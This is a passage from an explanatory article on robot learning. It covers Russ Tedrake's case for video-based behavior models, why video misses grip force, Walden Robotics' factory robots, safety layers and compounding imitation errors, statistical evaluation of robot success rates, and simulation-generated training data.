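This changes which data is worth collecting. If a team has simulated data of a particular KUKA industrial robot arm, Tedrake would also look for ordinary video of KUKA arms, so that the model can connect the simulation with the rest of its training data. He sees data from handheld grippers, remote control and head-mounted cameras as helping to make the same kind of connection.

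He also used the idea to define two terms. He defines an LBM as any model that takes in sequences of images and outputs actions, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) as an LBM built by further training a model of images and text. He thinks a video model is the better starting point when the robot has to keep track of more of the past. When his interviewer, Brian Heater, said that the robotics company Generalist had scrapped its model and started from scratch, Tedrake said that he "would not throw away the base model," though he thought Generalist was broadly building the same bridge.

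The reply concedes part of Kaelbling's point. At the debate, she had described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data and asked what the right balance was. A base model is prior knowledge because the robot has it before seeing its first demonstration, even though it comes from the internet rather than an engineer's equations. Billard made a related point when someone asked how much fluid dynamics a bird knows. She said the bird has a model in its brain, just not one written in mathematics. If a trained network can count as a model in that sense, part of the disagreement over data and models is about what "model" means.

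It is still an empirical question how much robot data a model needs to perform a task that it can already generate video of. The LBM study does not show whether a little more training is enough, because its network was not built on a video model.

### What video leaves out

Video is also a record of how things look, and much of manipulation depends on how hard the hand presses. Suppose two fingers hold a 300-gram glass. Friction keeps it from slipping only if

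2μN ≥ mg,

where N is the force from each finger, μ is the coefficient of friction and mg is the weight of the glass, about 2.9 newtons. If the glass is dry and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If it is wet and μ drops to 0.25, each finger needs 5.9. A camera would record nearly the same picture both times. A video model could learn where the fingers go, and perhaps that people take more care with wet glasses, but it never sees a force in newtons.

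Goldberg makes a similar objection to learning from YouTube, which he says holds about 35,000 years of video. He writes that recovering exact finger and object motions from flat images is an unsolved problem, and that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water. Tedrake's proposal partly avoids this problem because he would take general knowledge from the video and exact motions from robot data, but it does not avoid the problem of force.

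Tedrake knows this. At the time of the debate, according to MIT CSAIL, he said that applying large language models directly to robots would not be enough, and that robots need sensors for force, motion and touch. In the 2026 interview he argued for video models and did not mention touch. The two positions are compatible if a robot learns from video what objects are and what usually happens to them, and learns how hard to push from demonstrations on real hardware. But then the base model helps little with force. Force data has to come from robots or from people wearing sensors, like the volunteers in Rus's test kitchen, whose fingertip pressure her team records while they chop and pour. Nobody has worked out how many of Goldberg's 100,000 years this data accounts for.

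Both sides can cite TRI's record. In 2023 the institute emphasized touch. It republished on its website a Verge article that credited the researchers with giving robots "a sense of touch," and Columbia Engineering describes TRI's teaching method as focused on haptics, the feel of contact. The LBM that TRI tested in 2025 had no touch input, yet the team trained it to core and slice apples. One possible reason is that people move differently when they can feel or see resistance, so their recorded motions carry some of that information even when the robot can't feel anything.

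Another possible explanation for the success of camera-only policies is that the tasks tolerated errors in force. Pebblebed's *Tau Robotics*, an investor's profile of a humanoid company, cites a survey which found that imitation-learning models have not yet reached the level where force matters, apart from a few tasks such as pouring, inserting pegs and handling delicate objects. If so, the success of camera-only policies is little evidence that they can do jobs like scrubbing a pan or tightening a fitting, and factories have many such jobs.

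### More scale, then deployment

Tedrake claims less about generalization than he did on the debate stage. He told Automated that the LBM study had shown "the beginnings" of what he hopes for, because training on other tasks had made performance on individual tasks noticeably more robust. He called that the magic of multitask pretraining. This is a narrower achievement than a robot doing an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar building, and Tedrake did not dispute Heater's point that the tasks were still in controlled environments.

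Tedrake thinks scaling still has "more headroom," but allows that progress might stall. Others expect imitation to need a second stage. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, predicts that robotics will follow the same path as language models, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterward.

Tedrake sees deployment as the next milestone and said the field has to earn it. More capable robots would lead to more deployment, which would produce more data, which would make the robots more capable. Goldberg wants the same cycle, but to make the first robots good enough to sell, he would rely on classical engineering, while Tedrake would start from a large pretrained model.

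Tedrake also had a business that depended on the answer. The interview came out on July 1, 2026, but he recorded it before he had announced his company, and he said only that he hoped to announce it soon. By then its robots were working in a car plant.

### Walden Robotics

The company, Walden Robotics, split off from TRI in January and announced its plans on July 15, with Tedrake as chief executive and $300 million in funding at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Toyota and Deviation Capital led the round, and Axios (2026) also lists Nvidia, Boeing and Samsung Ventures among the investors. The name alludes to Thoreau's book. Tedrake says it stands for technology that lets people work "with greater purpose," and he often repeats Toyota's phrase about amplifying people, not replacing them.

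Walden's robots arrived at a Toyota plant in North America in February and moved from a pilot to production tasks in under two months, according to The Robot Report's *Walden Robotics launches at $1.1B valuation for general-purpose robots* (2026). They load and unload car parts, clean machinery and put together kits of parts for assembly. In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Data centers to factory floors* that they had worked full production shifts alongside people since May. According to Humanoid.guide, customers pay fees to use the robots instead of buying them, which leaves Walden with more of the risk that a robot won't be worth its cost.

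Working a full shift on a production line is a harder test than performing in a laboratory video, but the reports of the launch omit success rates, the number of robots working and how often a person had to step in. Toyota is also Walden's former parent and one of its lead investors, so its willingness to host the robots is weaker evidence of demand than a contract with an unconnected manufacturer would be. The Next Web's *Walden Robotics launches with $300M, and its factory humanoids have no legs* lists customers in aerospace, semiconductors and other industries, whereas The Robot Report uses the term "strategic partners."

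Stevens describes robots that keep learning on the job and ask for help when they need it. His source is Adrien Gaidon, Walden's chief strategy officer, who spoke at an event held by CoreWeave. CoreWeave's venture arm is another investor. Asking for help is sensible, and Goldberg notes that people also assist Ambi's sorting machines, which drop a package a few times an hour. In a car plant, though, each interruption can be expensive. Tedrake learned this as a teenage intern at a Ford plant, where he wrote software to control the airflow in a paint shop. It switched off the fans whenever something went wrong, because that seemed safe. The booth warmed by about a degree, past the limit in the union's agreement, and the workers walked off the line.

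Walden builds its own hardware and software. Tedrake said at the launch that the reason was that deployment had shown "off-the-shelf technology isn't quite ready." He also said that the focus on deployment "forces us to train the models differently," and promised details later. He had just spent three years on how to train such models, so the remark suggests that the laboratory's training methods had to change for deployment.

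The robots have a humanoid torso and two arms on a wheeled base. Less than a year earlier, Tedrake had been promoting the legged Atlas. He told Bloomberg, as quoted by The Next Web, that factory workers "aren't ready, and they don't want them yet." A wheeled robot can slow down and stop near people more easily than a walking robot, which has to keep balancing and may fall if someone cuts its power. This makes the wheeled robot simpler to certify under existing safety rules. The base also has room for bigger batteries and more computing power, and factory floors are flat enough for wheels.

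## What role remains for guarantees and physics models

Any engineer can explain why a wheeled robot stays upright when someone cuts its power, but nobody can explain in the same way what a learned policy will do with the robot's arms. Tedrake admits that practice is ahead of theory for learned policies, which is why he compares roboticists to behavioral scientists. But *Will Data Solve Robotics?* reports that he told the ICRA audience that "embracing data does not mean know-nothingism." He hoped that experiments on the new systems would eventually help researchers "build the right simple models to help us deeply understand."

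Tedrake wants to understand basic things, such as why so simple a training method finds good solutions in such enormous networks. He also told Automated that theory might have a practical use, helping engineers choose training data so that a robot learns as much as possible with as little computation as possible. In the meantime, factories need some assurance about robots that nobody fully understands. A Lyapunov certificate requires equations that nobody has for a camera image of a cluttered kitchen, and the assurances available for learned policies cover much less than such a certificate would.

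### A safety layer under the policy

One option is to put software that engineers do understand between the policy and the motors. When Toyota Research Institute announced its 60 skills in 2023, it said that safeguards built on Drake and its own control software kept the robots from hitting themselves or their surroundings. The announcement doesn't explain how. A common design lets the policy propose a motion u*, then computes the closest motion u that keeps a safe distance:

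minimize ‖u − u*‖² subject to d(q + u) ≥ d_min,

where q is the robot's present position and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. If the policy tries to move the hand 5 cm toward a wall that is 3 cm away, and the safety margin is 1 cm, the hand moves 2 cm.

This works whatever the network outputs, so nobody has to understand the network. But it protects only against obstacles that the model includes and places correctly. It also can't forbid all contact, because a robot has to touch things to do tasks like coring an apple, so someone has to decide which contacts to allow. And a robot that avoids hitting the table may still fail at its task, for example by dropping the plates.

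Atlas similarly uses a model-based controller beneath the learned policy to keep the robot balanced. When someone in the ICRA audience asked about safety, Goldberg pointed to a demonstration in which a lightweight robot shaved the roboticist Sami Haddadin with a sharp razor, using model-based control and no learning. Goldberg jokingly suggested trying it with a data-driven robot the following year.

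### When small errors grow

A safety layer can prevent some collisions, but it doesn't keep the robot on course. Every imitation policy makes small mistakes, and each one takes the robot slightly away from the situations in its demonstrations. Let e(t) be the robot's distance from the demonstrated path after t steps, and let ε be the new error at each step. In the simplest case,

e(t+1) = ρe(t) + ε,

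where ρ is the factor by which an existing error shrinks or grows. Starting from zero, the error stays below 10ε if ρ is 0.9. If ρ is 1.1, it reaches about 1,164ε after 50 steps. With ε at a tenth of a millimeter, the first robot stays within a millimeter of the path and the second misses by almost 12 centimeters.

In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), including Tedrake, worked out conditions under which imitation stays on course. Their policy outputs a sequence of small feedback controllers instead of bare actions:

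u = ū + K(x − x̄).

Here x̄ and ū are the state and action that the policy expects at that moment, and K corrects for any difference from x̄. For example, in a system that moves by x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) + u(t), replaying recorded actions leaves ρ at 1.1, but a controller with K = −0.2 lowers it to 0.9. Engineers who know the equations of motion can compute K around each demonstration with the same kind of linear-quadratic calculation that Tedrake used in LQR-Trees.

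Block and colleagues proved a guarantee for robots that use a generative model, such as a diffusion model, to accurately predict controllers that pull the robot back toward the demonstrated path. With a suitable way of adding noise, the distribution of the robot's states and actions at each step stays close to the demonstrators', and errors grow at most in proportion to the length of the task. The guarantee still holds when demonstrators pass an obstacle on either side, which earlier stability conditions ruled out.

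The noise makes the choice of side change gradually. Without it, a tiny difference in what the robot observes could flip the choice from left to right. Engineers often add noise to a policy's observations during training, but Block and colleagues also add it when the robot acts. They tested the controllers on a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor. With enough noise in the training data, a policy that learned controllers from one demonstration beat a policy that learned raw actions from ten, though its results varied a lot between training runs.

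The guarantee assumes that the policy can recover the system's full state from its observations and that the system moves smoothly. Block and colleagues say that stabilizing systems with contact "remains an outstanding challenge," so the theorem leaves out the hardest part of manipulation. It also guarantees only that the policy will imitate the demonstrators, including their failures, so if they drop one plate in twenty, a policy that imitates them perfectly will too.

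Three of the same researchers, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, later showed how badly imitation can go without these controllers. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), written without Tedrake, studies systems that settle down without any control. The expert in its examples acts smoothly and always does the same thing in the same state. The researchers proved that in some such systems, any smooth, deterministic policy learned only from demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with task length.

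The example in which ρ = 0.9 was safe assumed that the policy's mistakes stay the same size wherever the robot is. If they grow as the robot drifts, say to ε + 0.2e(t), the total is 1.1e(t) + ε and the error again grows without bound.

The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any policy of this simple kind that imitates well will destabilize one of them. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

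More complicated policies can avoid these runaway errors. In a simulation of one hard case, ordinary behavior cloning drifted badly, Diffusion Policy drifted less, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further. Diffusion Policy may therefore have an advantage even when every demonstrator does the task the same way, though Chi and colleagues gave a different reason for inventing it. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states also prevent runaway errors, even with ordinary behavior cloning. So does knowledge of the system's dynamics, at least in principle. A good physics model can help provide both the demonstrations and the knowledge of dynamics.

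### Counting successes

None of these theorems gives the success rate of a particular robot at a particular job. To learn that, engineers have to run the robot and count. Researchers at TRI and Princeton did so with a diffusion policy that cleans up a spill. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, report that it succeeded in 40 of 50 attempts with a familiar towel and mug. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in such a count, is

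[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 67% to 89%. When the researchers switched to a checkered towel and a taller mug, the same policy succeeded 14 times in 50, or 28%. The interval had been a fair estimate, but only for the first towel and mug.

Conditions can also change unintentionally. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a TRI policy that folded a shirt in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After a laboratory reorganization, it failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. The team could tell that something else had changed because it had carefully matched the shirt's starting position.

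Even the definition of success can be unclear. Three of the researchers watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed criteria in advance, having someone other than the criteria's author do the scoring, and alternating between policies without telling the evaluator which one is running. The LBM study followed much of this advice.

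They also recommend recording how a robot fails, because different failures need different fixes. Two policies for putting an energy bar on a tray succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts, which is no real difference. But the first usually failed because it couldn't grasp the bar or dropped it too soon, while the second picked it up every time and sometimes took it to the wrong place.

Some of their methods come from formal verification. An engineer can write a rule in temporal logic, such as "whenever the hand is touching something, it must be above a certain height," and a program computes by what margin each recorded run satisfied the rule. This is as precise as a proof, but it applies only to the recorded runs.

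Comparing two policies takes more trials than most researchers run. If they check after every trial and stop once the difference looks significant, they will too often find differences that aren't there. Snyder and colleagues devised a stopping rule that permits repeated checks while keeping the risk of a false alarm below a chosen level, usually 5%. For two versions of a towel-folding policy, with success rates of 56% and 92%, about 20 trials of each were enough. They also tested whether distracting objects made it harder for an open-source policy called Octo to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded 59% of the time when distractors were more common and 68% when they were rarer, but 100 trials of each were not enough to tell whether the difference was real. They estimate that researchers should allow for about 500 trials to detect a gap of this size, whereas robotics researchers typically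 run between 10 and 60.

Proving that a robot is reliable enough for a factory takes longer still. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 consecutive attempts without a failure, or about three shifts at 960 parts a shift. Showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 31 shifts, during which nobody can change the parts, the lighting or the policy. Walden says its robots keep learning on the job. Strictly speaking, the count for such a robot has to restart after every update.

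### Physics models as a source of data

Simulation makes it easier to run more trials. The LBM study ran 200 simulated attempts per test, compared with 50 real ones, which narrows the interval around a success rate of 80% to between 74% and 85%. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* explains that the team included simulated demonstrations in the training data partly so that it could use Drake to test policies that had learned mostly from real robots. But the interval applies only to the success rate in simulation, which can be far from the rate in the laboratory, as the kiwi task showed.

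Tedrake still contributes code to Drake. He joked on Automated that it is his "Horcrux," the object in which a Harry Potter villain hides a piece of his soul. His group now also uses Drake to produce training data, which makes the two sides of the ICRA debate less distinct. As an audience member pointed out there, synthetic data comes from a model.

In *Physics-Driven Data Generation for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Trajectory Optimization* (2025), Yang, Suh and colleagues, with Tedrake as senior author, used 24 human demonstrations to generate thousands of robot demonstrations. A person wearing a virtual reality headset rotated a virtual cube with their fingers while Drake calculated how the cube moved. Recording all 24 demonstrations took about seven minutes. Software then converted the finger movements into motions for two robot arms rotating a large box.

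When the researchers replayed the 24 translated demonstrations on simulated KUKA arms, only five worked, because the arms easily lost contact with the box. So they used a planner to search near each human motion for one that obeyed the physics and brought the box to its goal. They repeated this with random changes to the box's size, weight, friction and starting position, and 2,252 of 3,000 attempts succeeded.

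The person has already shown roughly where and when to touch the box, so the planner only has to improve the motion locally. Planners that explore at random can find a motion without a demonstration, but Yang and colleagues note that the resulting motions are often so varied that policies trained on them do worse.

The team then trained diffusion policies on either the original demonstrations or 500 to 1,000 generated ones. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

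| Robot | 24 original demonstrations | Best result with generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Allegro hand, simulated | 10 of 48 | 39 of 48 |
| Two KUKA arms, simulated | 27 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Two Franka arms, simulated | 14 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| Two KUKA arms, real | 6 of 23 | 17 of 23 |

The improvement on the real arms is too large to be luck, since the Wilson intervals (13% to 46% and 54% to 87%) don't overlap. The policy also needed no real-world demonstrations. But it got the box's position from a motion-capture system rather than from camera images, which avoided much of the difficulty of perception. It also struggled to recover once the box was far from any demonstrated position. Some of the remaining failures happened because the model left out part of the arms' shape, and the real arms twisted the box when that part touched it. A safety layer whose model left out the same part would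 also fail to account for that contact.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

A policy that works from camera images has to cope with differences in appearance as well as physics. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), again with Tedrake as senior author, trained policies on real and simulated data together. They chose one task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, so that they could study it thoroughly. A person steered the robot for the real demonstrations. A planner produced the simulated ones, and Drake rendered the images. The training loss was a weighted mix,

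L = αL_real + (1 − α)L_sim,

in which α sets how much the real data counts.

With 10 real demonstrations and no simulated data, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 real attempts. The best mixture of real and simulated data raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised the score from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded every time without simulated data. Adding more simulated data eventually stopped helping, and only more real data improved performance further.

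To measure these effects more precisely, the team used a second simulator in place of the real world and ran 200 trials per policy. The error in the policy's predicted actions followed a simple formula:

error ∝ S^(−0.285) · T^(−0.587),

where S is the number of demonstrations from the first simulator and T is the number from the stand-in for reality. Doubling S cuts the error by about 18%, and doubling T cuts it by about 33%. It therefore takes roughly four times as much simulated data to match the effect of doubling the "real" data, which may still be a bargain when a planner can generate 25,000 demonstrations. This is a small example of the simple models that Tedrake hoped would come from experiments. It describes one task, though, and it doesn't explain why the exponents have these values.

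The team also looked inside the networks, much as Tedrake recommends, by training a simple classifier to predict from a policy's internal activations whether an image was real or simulated. Even at the last layer before the policy's action, the classifier was right 74% to 93% of the time. The policies had learned to distinguish the real world from simulation, which they needed to do because the same push moves the block differently in each. When the researchers made the two simulators look identical but left their physics different, performance fell slightly. Adding a label that identified the simulator restored it.

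During a real-world attempt, one policy's actions mostly resembled the real demonstrations, even though it had trained on ten times as many simulated ones. The simulated data seemed to fill gaps in what the real demonstrations covered, which would explain why adding more of it eventually stops helping. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) examines how such mixtures of data work.

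Accurate physics seemed to matter more than accurate colors. The first simulator ignored momentum, a shortcut Tedrake's group had used in 2022 to speed up contact planning. When the researchers removed the difference in physics, the policy did 15.5% better. They expect accurate physics to matter less when the robot holds an object firmly, since the object can't slide and turn as a pushed block can.
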